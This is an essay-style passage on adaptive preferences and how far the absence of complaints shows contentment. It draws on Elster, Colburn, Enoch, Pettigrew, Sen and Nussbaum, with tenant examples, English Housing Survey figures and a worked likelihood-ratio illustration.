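# Adaptive preferences and silence as evidence of contentment

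## Why the absence of complaint needs explaining

A person has an adaptive preference when her beliefs about what is available have shaped what she wants. The usual illustration is Aesop's fable of the fox and the grapes, in which a hungry fox cannot reach ripe grapes high on a trellis and leaves saying that they are sour. La Fontaine's seventeenth-century version ends with the poet asking, in Elizur Wright's translation on Project Gutenberg, "Did he not better than to whine?" The French verb translated as "whine" is *se plaindre*, to complain. A fox who has decided that the grapes are sour has nothing to complain about, so counting complaints about grapes would not distinguish him from a fox who had just eaten some.

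The fable leaves open whether the fox really stopped wanting the grapes. In Aphra Behn's English quatrain of 1687, he still wants them, grieving in his heart and forcing a smile. Elster (2016), in *Sour grapes*, a chapter that first appeared in 1983, assumes that the fox did stop wanting them and asks why satisfying people's wants should be the test of a just arrangement when the arrangement may have produced those wants.

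The same puzzle arises for a whole population. Suppose a government opens an office for complaints, advertises it, and receives none for a year. Its people may live well and know it. They may also be unaware of what is wrong, used to it, or afraid of the office, or a clerk may be throwing their complaints away. The puzzle could also arise under a superintelligent ruler, meaning an AI system that is far more capable than any human and governs people on its own authority. No such ruler exists, but if one did and its population stopped complaining, someone would have to decide what the silence was evidence of.

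### Wants, satisfaction and real opportunities

Preference and satisfaction are different concepts. A preference is a ranking. A tenant prefers a dry flat to a damp one if, other things equal, she would rather have the dry one. Satisfaction is how well she feels or judges her situation to be going. She can be satisfied with her flat and still prefer a bigger one, and getting the bigger one may not make her more satisfied. According to Robeyns, a philosopher who writes on well-being, some utilitarians count happiness or satisfaction, while others count the fulfilment of preferences.

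A complaint is something a person does. The Housing Ombudsman's *Complaint Handling Code* (2024), which covers social landlords in England, defines it as "an expression of dissatisfaction, however made" about the landlord's service or conduct. A tenant who is miserable but never expresses it has therefore made no complaint, while one who is mostly satisfied can still complain about a dripping tap.

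Two more terms come from the capability approach, a framework for judging how well people's lives go that the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen pioneered. A functioning is what a person actually does or is. Crooked Timber's *Functionings and capabilities* (2014) lists being well-nourished, being depressed, travelling, voting and caring for a child as examples. A capability is the real opportunity to achieve a functioning, which requires more than a legal right. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011), a woman has the right to vote and nobody will stop her, but she lacks the capability because the nearest polling station is 200 kilometres away and she has no transport. A woman who lives close to the polling station but risks bodily harm if she uses it also lacks the capability. A citizen who could easily vote but stays at home has the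 capability without the functioning.

Complaining is also a functioning. An empty complaints file shows that nobody complained, but not whether anybody had the capability to, and a right to complain on paper does not settle that either. The Housing Ombudsman's Code, which has had legal backing since April 2024, describes low complaint volumes as "potentially a sign that residents are unable to complain" and states that landlords must not treat high volumes as a bad mark.

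### Four links from a bad condition to a recorded complaint

Between a bad condition and an entry in somebody's file, four things have to happen.

1. The person notices the condition.
2. She wants it otherwise.
3. She thinks that speaking is worth what it may cost her.
4. Someone who keeps the record hears her and writes it down.

*The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1981), a founding paper in the sociology of law, provides the nearest published model. It has three steps: naming, blaming and claiming. A person names an injury when she tells herself that an experience has harmed her. She blames when she holds someone responsible and believes that something might be done. She claims when she asks that party for a remedy. The paper's best example is asbestosis. Shipyard workers who installed insulation assumed they would have trouble breathing after ten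 years, and the condition became an acknowledged disease, with compensation attached, only when they stopped taking it for granted. Kritzer, who studies how lawsuits develop, calls the first step the "recognition barrier".

The four links differ from that model in two places. Felstiner and colleagues define an injurious experience as one that the person disvalues, which makes noticing and minding almost one step. The four links separate them because a person can see her condition clearly and yet have stopped minding it, and this is where adaptive preferences operate. The second difference is that blaming has no separate link. Someone who thinks that nobody is responsible, or that nothing can be done, has no reason to accept the drawbacks of speaking, so her case belongs at the third link.

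The borders are not perfectly sharp. The shipyard workers probably stayed silent partly because they didn't notice an illness and partly because they noticed the breathlessness but didn't think to want anything better.

A hypothetical tenant with black mould in her bedroom could be missing from her landlord's complaints log for four different reasons. The mould may be hidden behind the wardrobe, so she has a cough but doesn't know why. She may see the mould but think it is normal because she has only ever lived in damp flats. She may want it gone but keep quiet and buy bleach because she suspects the landlord would rather find a new tenant than replace the plaster. Or she may write to complain, but the letting agent never logs her message. A neighbour who likes her dry flat would also have no complaint on file, so the log can't distinguish her from the tenant with mould in any of these four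 cases.

Each break calls for a different repair. The tenant with the hidden mould needs an inspection, the frightened one needs protection from eviction, and the one whose letter vanished needs a better agent. People disagree about what, if anything, the tenant who no longer minds needs. A well-meaning observer who guesses the wrong link can do harm. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* recounts the philosopher Serene Khader's warning that people who look for adaptive preferences may psychologize structural constraints, attributing to a woman's wants what is really due to her options. In the mould case, someone making this mistake would prescribe consciousness-raising to a tenant who knows exactly what she wants but fears eviction if she says so.

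Of the four links, the third is the easiest to study, because one can simply ask people who thought about complaining why they didn't. The English Housing Survey, a government survey, does this. Its latest findings on private renters came out on 14 May 2026, according to Propertymark's *English Housing Survey presents baseline for PRS before Renters’ Rights Act* (2026); the Act in the title is a reform of private renting. LandlordZONE, a trade news site, reports the reasons that tenants gave for keeping quiet:

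| Reason for not complaining | Share giving it |
|---|---|
| Did not want to cause a problem with the landlord or agent | 40% |
| Did not believe anything would be done | 35% |
| Too much hassle, too much time | 31% |
| Worried about retaliation | 23% |
| Issue not important enough to raise | 18% |
| Worried that the tenancy would not be renewed | 14% |

Many tenants evidently gave several reasons, since the shares add up to well over 100%. Nearly all of these are third-link reasons, given by people who wanted something fixed but judged that complaining wasn't worth it. The exception is the 18% who thought the issue was too small. Some of them had small issues, but others may have had large ones they had grown used to, and both groups would have given the same answer.

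The tenants' pessimism has some support. Half of those who did complain were unhappy with the outcome. Shelter, a housing charity that campaigns on the issue, reported from a 2023 YouGov poll of 2,006 private renters that those who complained about disrepair were more than twice as likely to be given an eviction notice. This doesn't show that complaining led to the notices, since a bad landlord could both neglect repairs and evict tenants for other reasons. But the association may still make tenants nervous about complaining.

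Such surveys largely miss the first two links. In the English Housing Survey for 2020–21, 17% of private renters, about 772,000 households, had considered complaining to their landlord or agent. Of those, 77% complained and 23% did not. So roughly 13% of all private renters complained, 4% considered it but held back, and 83% never considered it. The question about reasons applies only to the 4%. The 83% includes renters who were content as well as those who had not noticed a problem or had stopped minding one, and the figures cannot separate these groups. Most of the 83% may well have been content, since many tenants report positive experiences, according to Propertymark's account of the 2026 survey. Still, Fitzgerald and Dickins (1981), in *Disputing in Legal and Nonlegal Contexts*, were right to point out that many injuries which people do not perceive "have no hope of being recorded",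 however good the survey.

The fourth link depends partly on definitions. Under the Ombudsman's Code, a resident who asks for a repair has made a service request, which the landlord must record separately from complaints. A resident who reports dissatisfaction in a survey has not made a complaint either, though the landlord should, wherever possible, tell her how to make one. These distinctions are sensible for running a complaints office, but they mean that a tenant can report mould and mark herself "very dissatisfied" on a survey without either being recorded as a complaint.

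### How much silence is worth as evidence

None of this makes silence worthless. People with nothing to complain about mostly don't complain, and that ought to count for something. The likelihood ratio measures how much. It is the probability of an observation if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. For a silent person the ratio is

P(silent | content) ÷ P(silent | badly off)

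where the upright bar means "given that she is". A ratio of 1 means that the silence is no evidence either way.

The numbers from here on are invented. In a population of 1,000 people, 700 are content and 300 are badly off. Of the content people, 665 (95%) stay silent and 35 complain about something anyway. How strongly silence indicates contentment then depends on how many of the badly off also stay silent. This example compares an outspoken population, where 30% of them stay silent, with a muted one, where 94% do.

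| | Outspoken population | Muted population |
|---|---|---|
| Badly off and silent | 90 | 282 |
| Content and silent | 665 | 665 |
| All silent people | 755 | 947 |
| Chance that a silent person is content | 88% | 70% |
| Likelihood ratio | 3.2 | 1.01 |
| Complaints received | 245 | 53 |

In the outspoken population, an observer who meets a silent person can raise her estimate that the person is content from 70% to 665/755, or about 88%. In the muted population, her estimate stays at about 70% (665/947), so silence is almost no evidence of contentment.

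Working in odds gives the same result. Before any observation, the odds that a person is content are 7 to 3, or about 2.33. Multiplying these odds by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds. A ratio of 3.17 raises them to about 7.4, a probability of 88%, while a ratio of 1.01 raises them to about 2.36, a probability of 70%.

Both populations in the table contain 300 badly off people, but the muted one produces about a fifth as many complaints. A ruler who judged by the number of complaints would call the muted population happier. Its complaints are also misleading. Badly off people make 210 of the 245 complaints in the outspoken population, but only 18 of the 53 in the muted one. An official who honestly investigated every complaint in the muted population would find that about two thirds came from people who were doing fine, and might conclude that complainers are mostly grumblers.

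A population can reach 94% silence without a tyranny. If each of the four links holds half the time for people who have got past the one before, the share of badly off people whose complaint reaches the file is ½ × ½ × ½ × ½, or about 6%, and the other 94% are silent. Each link has to hold more than nine times in ten to produce the outspoken population's figure. A single link that almost always fails, as when everyone fears the ruler, gives the same 94% even if the other three always hold, so an observer cannot tell from the total which situation she is in.

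She can't work out the 94% from the complaints either, because 53 complaints from 1,000 people would also fit a population in which everybody is content and about one in twenty likes to grumble. She needs to know how many people are badly off from some source other than what they report. Felstiner and colleagues sketch how this could work for people exposed to radiation from a nuclear test site. If the dose implies that 30% of those exposed will develop cancer, and a study finds that only 10% of those exposed know they are sick, then two thirds of the sick are silent at the first link. They add that asking people about symptoms can change what they notice. Cancer is also an easy case, because everyone agrees that it is bad to have.

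That agreement disappears when people's wants have adapted. The arithmetic assumed that each person is either content or badly off, but the tenant who can see the mould and no longer minds it fits both descriptions. Suppose that half of the 282 silent, badly off people in the muted population are like her. The share of silent people who are content is 70% if people like her count as badly off and 85% if they count as content. More data about who complains will not show which figure is right, because the disagreement is over what contentment has to be like before it can be taken at face value.

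There are three main positions on the tenant's contentment. The first is that it is suspect because of how she came by it, if she came to think less of dry flats without realising it once they were out of reach, as Elster supposes the fox did with the grapes. The second, which grows out of Sen's criticism of happiness as a measure of how well people live, is that it is suspect because of what she lacks, however her wants were formed. The third is that her adapted contentment is still hers and deserves respect from anyone who proposes to overrule it.

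## The view that a want is suspect because of how it was formed

In *Sour grapes*, Elster directs his question about the fox at every variety of utilitarianism, including those that count average or total satisfaction. Suppose a utilitarian official has to decide who gets the grapes.

1. The official gives weight to what people want and to nothing else.
2. The fox doesn't want the grapes, because he thinks they are sour.
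3. By the official's lights, then, he loses nothing if she keeps them from him.
4. But he thinks they are sour only because he was already convinced that he would never get them.
5. So the official can't justify the exclusion by pointing to what he wants, because the exclusion is what changed his wants.

The fox may be cheerful throughout. The fault is in the official's reasoning, since she defends an allocation by citing wants that the allocation produced. Any allocation could pass that test if people adapted quickly enough. If they adapted without limit, she would have no guidance, because people would come to want whatever she chose.

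A landlord makes the same mistake if he defends a damp flat by saying that his tenant doesn't mind damp, when she stopped minding because he had only damp flats to let. Her silence is then an effect of the damp flat and can't count in its favour.

If the argument applied to every want that circumstances had influenced, it would make nearly every want suspect. Someone may love sailing because she grew up by the sea, and nothing seems wrong with that. Elster therefore distinguishes adaptation from several things that resemble it.

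### What adaptation is not

Elster distinguishes learning from getting used to something with a case borrowed from Sen, in which a farm labourer would rather stay in the countryside although factory work in the city pays more. If he moves anyway and comes to prefer the city, he may have learned what city life is like or merely got used to it. Elster's test is whether he would still prefer the city after moving back. He would if he had learned something, but if he had only got used to the city, he would come to prefer the countryside again. Elster admits that the test is imperfect, since an addiction can also permanently change what someone wants.

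The difference matters because a utilitarian can take account of learning. She can give more weight to the wants of people who have tried both lives, and could even let people experiment before they settle. Elster objects that people who spent alternate years in the city and the countryside would choose with better information but would have less character. She can't take account of habituation in the same way. If the labourer prefers whichever place he happens to live in, his ranking gives her no reason to put him in either. She could still measure how satisfied he would be living in each place, and choose the countryside if he would be happier there. Elster grants this, but thinks that measuring satisfaction creates worse problems.

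*The American Soldier*, a 1949 study of servicemen by Samuel Stouffer, found more frustration about promotion in the services where the chances of promotion were better. The sociologist Robert Merton thought that frequent promotions had given the men excessive hopes. Elster suggests that the men may instead have stopped wanting promotion where it was rare, and started wanting it again where it became common and fair enough to be worth hoping for. A utilitarian might dismiss frustration that came from unrealistic hopes. But to dismiss frustration that came from wanting more, she would have to judge wants, which the standard theory does not allow. If Elster's explanation is right, people could complain more when their prospects improve.

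Merton's explanation involves something close to wishful thinking, which Elster also separates from adaptation. Wishful thinking changes what a person believes about her situation, while adaptation changes how she values it. Someone who has missed a promotion is thinking wishfully if he tells himself that his superiors fear his ability. If he tells himself that the top job isn't worth having, that is sour grapes. La Fontaine's fox is a less clear case, because he gets the facts about the grapes wrong.

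Adaptation also differs from precommitment, in which a person deliberately restricts her own options. Some couples marry partly to make it harder to leave each other on a whim. Their wish to stay together led to the restriction, whereas in adaptation the restriction leads to the wish. Elster applies the same point to political submission. Drawing on the historian Paul Veyne's work on classical antiquity, he accepts that subjects may come to glorify their rulers, but he takes this to be a result of their submission, and so no evidence that they wanted the ruler in the first place. The order can become unclear over time, since being married may later become the reason a couple wants to stay together.

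Adaptation doesn't require a manipulator either. The political theorist Steven Lukes described shaping what people want as the supreme exercise of power. Elster replies that rulers benefit when their subjects are content with little, but that the subjects are content because constant frustration would be unbearable, not because it suits their rulers. He also doubts that rulers can produce such wants on purpose, and thinks they succeed only as a by-product of doing something else. That seems too strong, given how much advertisers spend on shaping wants. But even if he is wrong about that, people can adapt without being manipulated, so a ruler who has never run a propaganda campaign can't conclude that adaptation played no part in his subjects' contentment.

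The contrast with character planning is the hardest to draw, and later writers have argued about it most. Stoics and Buddhists also try to want what they can have, but Elster does not object to this, because they act on a second-order desire, a desire about what to desire. The fox has no such plan, and something like a drive relieves his discomfort without his awareness.

Elster thinks adaptation and planning also tend to have different results. A planner can aim to fit her wants exactly to what is possible, while adaptation tends to overshoot and leave people meeker than their situation requires. For example, a tenant who can't get her bedroom replastered, but could get an extractor fan by asking, may stop wanting either. Adaptation also usually lowers people's opinion of what they can't have, while planning usually raises their opinion of what they can. A man in a disappointing marriage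 can dwell on the faults of the women who turned him down, or learn to appreciate the good points of the woman who accepted him.

These are only tendencies. Elster says that, in general, one can tell adaptation from character planning only by looking at how the want came about. This makes silence hard to interpret. Two tenants may have the same flat and the same wants, and neither may have complained, yet on Elster's view one tenant's contentment may deserve to be taken at face value while the other's does not.

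### Berlin's problem and Elster's safeguard

Adaptive preferences cause a similar difficulty for theories of freedom. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin pointed out that if being free meant being able to do whatever one wants, a person could become freer by getting rid of her wants. A prisoner who no longer wished to leave his cell would be as free as anybody. Berlin found this unacceptable and moved towards measuring freedom by the number and importance of the things a person could do, including things she doesn't want to do now but might want to do later.

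Elster thinks Berlin was too quick to stop defining freedom in terms of what people want. Berlin's example was of people manipulated, through conditioning, into losing their desires. Elster agrees that satisfying the wants they have left doesn't make them free, and he takes the same view of wants that have adapted without the person's awareness. But he thinks someone who has deliberately trained herself to want only what she can get may be free in the sense the Stoics intended. He therefore proposes that a free person is one who is free to do everything she autonomously wants to do.

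This requires an account of autonomous wants, which Elster admits he can't give. He can list ways in which wants go wrong, but he can't say with confidence that the remaining wants are autonomous. His safeguard avoids part of this problem. Elster argues that if a person wants to do something, is free to do it, and knows she is also free not to do it, then necessity can't have shaped her want. He concludes that, other things being equal, her freedom depends on the number and importance of the things that meet these conditions.

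He adds a weaker sign that a person's wants can be trusted. If she wants to do many things that she is not free to do, she evidently doesn't habitually trim her wants to fit her options. That is some reason to trust her other wants, including wants for things she has no choice about. By the same reasoning, a tenant who complains bitterly about the rent and the noise, although she knows that nothing will change, probably doesn't adapt easily. If she never mentions the damp, her silence about it is better evidence of contentment than the silence of a neighbour who never complains about anything.

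Elster notes that the safeguard rules out only adaptation and that other disreputable processes may still have shaped the want. The safeguard also seems to depend on his claim that adaptation is reversible. Suppose the tenant has lived with damp for twenty years and turns down a dry flat at the same rent. She meets all the conditions on the day of the offer, but her taste for the old flat may have formed during the twenty years when she had no choice. If adaptation reverses once the constraint is gone, a preference formed that way should fade as she gets used to having the option. That may take time, so her refusal is stronger evidence against adaptation if the offer has been open for a while.

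*Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings*, a later article, argues that theories of freedom do not need such repairs, because a person's all-things-considered preferences still contain information about whether having an option contributes to her self-expression. Someone with no wish to emigrate might prefer an open border to a closed one, because staying then expresses something about her. A ranking of freedom based on this broader preference would count closing the border as a loss. This looks right for someone who still wants to have the option. It is less clear what the ranking would register if she had also stopped caring whether the border was open.

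### Colburn's covert influence

Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, argues that Elster's failure to define autonomy matters more than Elster allows. Elster treats autonomy as what remains after removing the wants that bad processes produce. But he also thinks adaptation is bad because it damages autonomy, so each idea depends on the other. Colburn also finds a gap in Elster's contrast between adaptation and character planning. In both, a person's beliefs about her limits change what she wants, and Elster describes the difference in several ways that don't pick out the same cases.

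Colburn rejects one possible reading, that adaptation is a causal process and character planning isn't. A Stoic's training also has causes, unless character planning lets people escape physical determinism, and Elster offers no argument that it does.

Another reading is that adaptive preferences are suspect because they form unconsciously. This fits the phrase about things happening behind the fox's back, but it would make far too many wants suspect. People don't normally decide to become hungry or sleepy, and eating because one is hungry conflicts with autonomy only on a very strict view of autonomy.

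Colburn spends longest on Elster's remark that drives shape adaptive preferences, while meta-preferences (preferences about which preferences to have) shape those formed by character planning. This matches a well-known theory of autonomy, developed by Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin, on which people are autonomous when their higher-order preferences endorse their ordinary ones. An example by the philosopher Marilyn Friedman is a problem for this reading. A woman has grown up believing that she should obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she also wants not to have such disobedient wants, and the second want unconsciously suppresses the first. On this reading, that is character planning and therefore harmless. Yet her wish to be obedient may itself be an adaptation to a society that offers little to independent women. Colburn also describes the reverse case, in which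 someone who is always ravenous deliberately cultivates a taste for cheap food so that she can eat more. A drive causes this change, but she plainly planned it.

Colburn's replacement starts by defining a person as autonomous if she decides for herself what is valuable and lives by that decision. She decides for herself if she is disposed to judge, if she reflected, that the things she pursues are valuable, and nothing subverts that reflection. One thing that subverts it is covert influence, Colburn's term for an influence that explains a person's want, is hidden from her, and would no longer explain the want if it weren't hidden.

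He takes his main example from the philosopher Roger Crisp. A cinema inserts single-frame advertisements for ice cream into a film, too brief for anyone to notice. Suppose they work, and a woman who came in with no thought of ice cream now wants some. If asked why, she would say that it is delicious. An observer who knows about the advertisements would ignore her answer, because that isn't why she wants the ice cream. If the observer tells her about them, she may find that she has reasons of her own for wanting ice cream, and those reasons then explain her want. Or she may disown the want, which then becomes a craving she would rather be without. Either way, once she knows about the advertisements, they alone can no longer explain a want that she sincerely accepts as hers.

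Ordinary hunger is different, because a man who learns which hormones make him hungry is still hungry for the same reason as before. The process was unconscious but not covert, so his hunger isn't suspect on Colburn's view.

The fox fits the definition. He says he doesn't want the grapes because they are sour, but an onlooker would say it is because they are too high. If he realised that their height was his only reason for thinking them sour, he could no longer dislike them for being sour. A Stoic, by contrast, can give the true explanation of her wants, and it still holds once she knows it. Colburn mentions an odd intermediate case in which a person fails to retrain her own wants and knowingly hires an expert in covert persuasion to do it. He counts this as character planning, although the expert's methods are hidden from her.

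The definition works less well for someone who never formed a false belief. The tenant may simply have lost interest in dry flats. If a friend tells her that she stopped minding the damp because she couldn't afford anything better, she may reply that this is probably true and that she still doesn't mind. The explanation still holds once she knows it, which suggests that it was never covert. Colburn could say that adaptation is unconscious by definition, so that her want stops being adaptive once she understands it, but he tries not to rely on that. Or he could accept that her want was never adaptive in the bad sense. That may be the right answer, but the same would then be true of many people whom writers on the subject usually worry about.

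Colburn acknowledges that his repair depends on his conception of autonomy, for which he offers only a small and indirect argument, and that it won't persuade anyone who thinks autonomy doesn't matter. He thinks such a person needs to explain what else could be wrong with adaptive preferences.

*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2020) argues that adaptation occurs in character planning as well as in sour grapes, and that the problem, where there is one, is a mistake in reasoning. For example, a car buyer with a long commute might care more about fuel efficiency than about an elegant interior, then decide that interiors matter more when she learns that the efficient model is unavailable. She now has a reason to buy the elegant car, but her commute is just as long, so she has no reason to change her mind about what matters in a car.

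Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, reaches a similar diagnosis. Offering someone a lot of money to believe that the number of stars is even may make the belief worth having, but it is no evidence that the belief is true. Similarly, the fox's relief at no longer wanting the grapes is no evidence about the grapes themselves. Enoch adds that adapting can still be very sensible overall, and is sometimes a way to survive. If the tenant stopped minding the damp because minding was painful, then nothing about the damp itself produced her indifference, and neither her indifference nor the silence that results from it is evidence that the damp is tolerable.

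### Enoch on wants that injustice has shaped

Enoch doesn't think this irrationality makes a want any less the person's own. His claim about autonomy is narrower than Elster's or Colburn's, and he first sets aside cases that only look adaptive. In one of his examples, a teenager would most like to be a composer, then a philosopher, then a lawyer. She discovers she lacks the talent for composing and chooses philosophy over law. Her preferences haven't adapted, because she always preferred philosophy to law. Her preference would be adaptive only if she came to prefer philosophy to music, so that she would now turn down a career as a great composer.

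The same care is needed with a woman who chooses to become a man's third wife in a polygamous community. She may prefer this to staying single there, or to the hardships of leaving, while still thinking that an equal marriage would be better. In that case she has chosen the best of her bad options, and an outsider who removed it without improving the others would wrong her further. Enoch also cites work by the philosopher Peter Railton on people with permanent colostomy bags, whose satisfaction has adapted, in that they report more well-being than they had expected, but who would still prefer to live without the bag.

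Some cases remain after this sorting. Enoch's central example is a young woman in a highly conservative society where women commonly go hungry so that their husbands and sons can eat more than they need. She does the same and wholeheartedly believes in it. According to theories that locate the problem in conflict within a person, nothing is wrong here, since all her higher-order preferences agree. Enoch thinks this complete agreement may only show how deep the oppression goes.

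He also rejects the idea that her preference lacks autonomy because of its content. A woman could go hungry for her husband out of pure love, in a society where nobody expected it of her, and that might be her own choice. If someone used unjust means to replace a person's bad preference with a good one, the new preference would still not be autonomous. He concludes that a preference's autonomy depends on its history, and that the woman's preference lacks autonomy because unjust conditions, which violate her rights, helped to cause it.

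The fox's case is different on this account because nobody wronged him. His change of heart may be irrational, but it has no autonomy deficit of this kind. Enoch imagines another version in which the fox is entitled to the grapes and can easily reach them, but Aesop takes them away because he needs a story. If the fox then stops wanting them, his new preference isn't autonomous.

For an injustice to make a want less autonomous, it must be done to the person whose want it is, and it must cause the want in what Enoch calls "the appropriate way". Suppose that a kidnapper locks a man in a room for years with little in it but a piano, and that the man comes to love playing and keeps it up after his release. The kidnapping caused his love of the piano, but its injustice seems incidental, and Enoch doesn't think it makes his playing any less autonomous. Enoch concedes that he can't say exactly what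 separates this case from the hungry woman's. He also treats autonomy as a matter of degree, which falls as the injustice gets worse or plays a larger part in causing the want. And he allows that people can make such a want their own, perhaps by understanding where it came from and still endorsing it.

These conditions can give different answers from Elster's and Colburn's, as three imaginary tenants show, all of whom have stopped minding the mould.

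| How she stopped minding | Elster and Colburn | Enoch |
|---|---|---|
| Without realising it, after a flood left no dry flats in town | Suspect | Not suspect on grounds of injustice |
| Without realising it, because her landlord illegally refuses repairs | Suspect | Suspect |
| By deliberate effort, because her landlord illegally refuses repairs | Not suspect as adaptation | Suspect, unless she has made the want her own |

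According to Enoch, when the hungry woman gives up another meal, her choice lacks autonomy, so it doesn't add the value to her life that writing one's own life story usually adds. But she is still a full agent, and the fault is in her situation. She also keeps what Enoch calls sovereignty, the last word on matters that are hers to decide, and overruling her would be an attack on it. So an observer could accept Enoch's argument, refuse to treat her lack of complaint as proof that all is well, and still have no licence to interfere.

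### Pettigrew's objection

In *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, Pettigrew (2024) offers counterexamples to this view. In the first, a gay man in a violently homophobic society prefers to solve his problems alone. He can't stop street attacks or police intimidation on his own, so he grudgingly joins a group of activists. Over the years he comes to value working with them so much that he wouldn't go back to acting alone even if he could succeed alone. Oppression directly caused his new preference, but Pettigrew hesitates to call it nonautonomous.

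Enoch could answer that the activist knows exactly what injustice led him to the group and endorses the result, so he may have made the preference his own. Pettigrew's second example is harder to answer this way. He imagines a society that credits boys with innate wisdom and never corrects them. It raises girls much as many modern parents would, giving them plenty of freedom but criticising them when they are selfish or cruel. The men turn out badly, while the women turn out well and come to value the limits on their behaviour. The arrangement is unjust to the women, since it treats them as less capable of running their own lives. But Pettigrew is reluctant to say that their decent values are any less their own, and the women needn't have reflected on where those values came from.

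Enoch could keep his view, since he already holds that a good preference lacks autonomy if someone used unjust means to produce it. The two philosophers' intuitions would then conflict, perhaps partly because they have different means in mind. Ordinary criticism from a parent leaves a child more room to make up her own mind than hypnosis or a beating would, even if the parent has an unjust motive for criticizing only girls.

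Pettigrew develops this idea in the later *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026). He still holds that unjust social pressure makes a want suspect, but now argues that whether consent based on the want is fully effective depends on how exactly the pressure works. He describes a woman who gives away an ornament because other people have always punished her for wanting things for herself. She has become sincerely self-denying, since someone who really has the wants that others demand won't slip up and be punished. He also describes a patient who agrees to a dangerous operation because everything in her society, from films to school lessons, has taught her that a life without work is worthless. The threat of punishment left the first woman little room to decide what to want, while the patient had room to decide but no access to other ways of thinking.

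Pettigrew contrasts them with Holt, who has never wanted children but has one because Holt's partner insists and childless people face stigma and material penalties. Looking after the child changes Holt's view of parenting, and games that once seemed dull and repetitive become part of a shared bond. If Holt later agrees to a second child, Pettigrew thinks this consent is fully effective, even though injustice led to the preference behind it. The pressure forced Holt to pay close attention to raising a child but left Holt to judge what it was like.

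This brings Pettigrew close to Elster's distinction between adapting and learning, and it has the same practical difficulty. Holt can't give the child back, so Holt also has a strong motive to find parenthood rewarding. Either close attention or the wish to avoid regret could produce the same affectionate parent. Elster suggests reversing the situation to see whether the preference reverses too, but that is hardly possible here.

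Enoch's condition therefore gives us only a reason to look closely at how injustice shaped a want. Even this requires a way to recognise injustice, and Pettigrew argues that Enoch's account threatens to be circular here. He imagines a society that gives women caring roles and men roles that reward self-interest. Women become somewhat more altruistic and men somewhat more selfish, neither to an unreasonable degree, and everyone's role suits them. Whether this society is unjust depends partly on whether its satisfied preferences should count, which on Enoch's account depends on whether the society is unjust. Pettigrew worries that an observer couldn't tell whether the society is unjust, and he thinks there may be no fact about whether it is.

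The reasoning is circular only if one judges injustice partly by whether people get what they want. Enoch appeals to rights and entitlements instead, and in his version of the fable Aesop has stolen the grapes regardless of how the fox now feels about them. Treating Pettigrew's society the same way would require a standard of what its women are owed that doesn't depend on their present wants, such as whether they could take up the other roles if they chose. Khader builds objective values of this sort into her account of adaptive preferences. An official with such a standard could check whether the society wronged its women without first tracing how they came to want what they want.

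## The view that a want is suspect because of what the person lacks

On Amartya Sen's view, before asking why a woman wants what she wants, an official should find out whether she has enough to eat, can see a doctor and can safely leave the house. If she lacks these things, her contentment doesn't show that she is doing well, whether it came from sour grapes, lifelong habit or deliberate effort.

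### Small mercies

Sen objects to any measure of well-being based on happiness or the fulfilment of desires, because both depend on what people have learned to expect. In a passage that LibreTexts reproduces, he writes that someone who is underfed, ill and without shelter can still score highly on either measure if she has learned to have realistic desires and to "take pleasure in small mercies". Begon's *Disability, Rationality, and Justice* quotes a similar passage about a hopeless beggar, a dominated housewife and a hardened unemployed person, who suppress intense suffering because they have to go on living. Begon points out that these people, unlike the fox, aren't obviously fooling themselves. Many know that they suffer and work hard at not feeling it.

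The trouble with measuring satisfaction is easiest to see when someone uses the ratings to decide who gets help. Suppose a landlord can afford one repair and asks his tenants to rate their flats out of ten. A tenant who has lived with mould for twenty years rates hers 7 and would rate it 8 without the mould. A newcomer used to better flats has a dripping tap. She rates her flat 4 and would rate it 7 with the tap fixed. If the landlord wants the largest gain in satisfaction, he will fix the tap. The first tenant loses the repair because she has put up with the mould for so long. Sen thinks deprived people often lose out in this way. He cites a 1944 survey near Calcutta in which widows reported far less ill health than widowers, although widows tended to be worse off.

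A defender of happiness could reply that the first tenant has learned to be happy in a mouldy flat, so the tap really does matter more. A better questionnaire wouldn't answer this, since Sen's point is that adapted people may really feel the pleasure they report. He also needs to claim that being unable to get enough food matters in itself, and not only because the person is dissatisfied. Nussbaum calls this the argument from intrinsic worth in *Women and Human Development*. The facts about adaptation don't prove it, because someone who believes that only feelings matter can accept that feelings adapt and go on counting them. But she must also accept that if a ruler fully adapted people to a very low standard of living, they would be no worse off than contented people who had plenty. Most people would find that hard to believe, which is the main support for Sen's position.

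Sen therefore measures capabilities, meaning people's real opportunities. The tenant with the mould has less opportunity to live in a healthy home than the newcomer, whatever ratings they give. Capabilities also distinguish people who do the same thing for different reasons. A starving person and a fasting person both go without food, but only the fasting person could eat.

### Nussbaum's list

Sen has never wanted to say exactly which capabilities matter most. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum does, and she argues that nobody can explain what is wrong with adaptive preferences without doing so. As a child she wanted to be the best opera singer in the world, but she later dropped the idea. Short men give up on basketball, and children stop wanting to fly like birds. Like the fox, these people adjust to their limits without planning to, and they are probably better off for it. People under feudalism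 who didn't aspire to political equality had also adjusted. Nussbaum thinks their case is different because people have a right to political equality but no right to be opera stars.

Elster could borrow a reply from Enoch's example of the would-be composer. A woman who gave up on opera may still think it would have been the best life for her, in which case her preference hasn't adapted. But many adults have simply lost interest in what they longed for at twelve, and there seems to be nothing wrong with that.

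Nussbaum's list sets out central capabilities that all citizens should have, whatever else they want. They include health, bodily integrity, education, political liberty, and the opportunity to seek work and hold property on equal terms with men. The list is a basis for constitutional guarantees, not a complete account of a good life. She says that when people decide on those guarantees, they shouldn't count a habitual preference for going without something on the list, but should count an equally habitual preference for having it. Someone who judged wants only by how they formed would have no reason to treat the two preferences differently, since both come from habit.

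Martha Nussbaum thinks injustice, ignorance, fear and habit can all deform what people want, and she illustrates this with women she met in India. One of them, Vasanti, stayed for years with a husband who abused her. Vasanti thought the abuse was painful and bad, but also part of a woman's lot, something that came with depending on men and leaving her own family for her husband's home. She was afraid she wouldn't survive if she left. It hadn't occurred to her that she had rights and that he was violating them.

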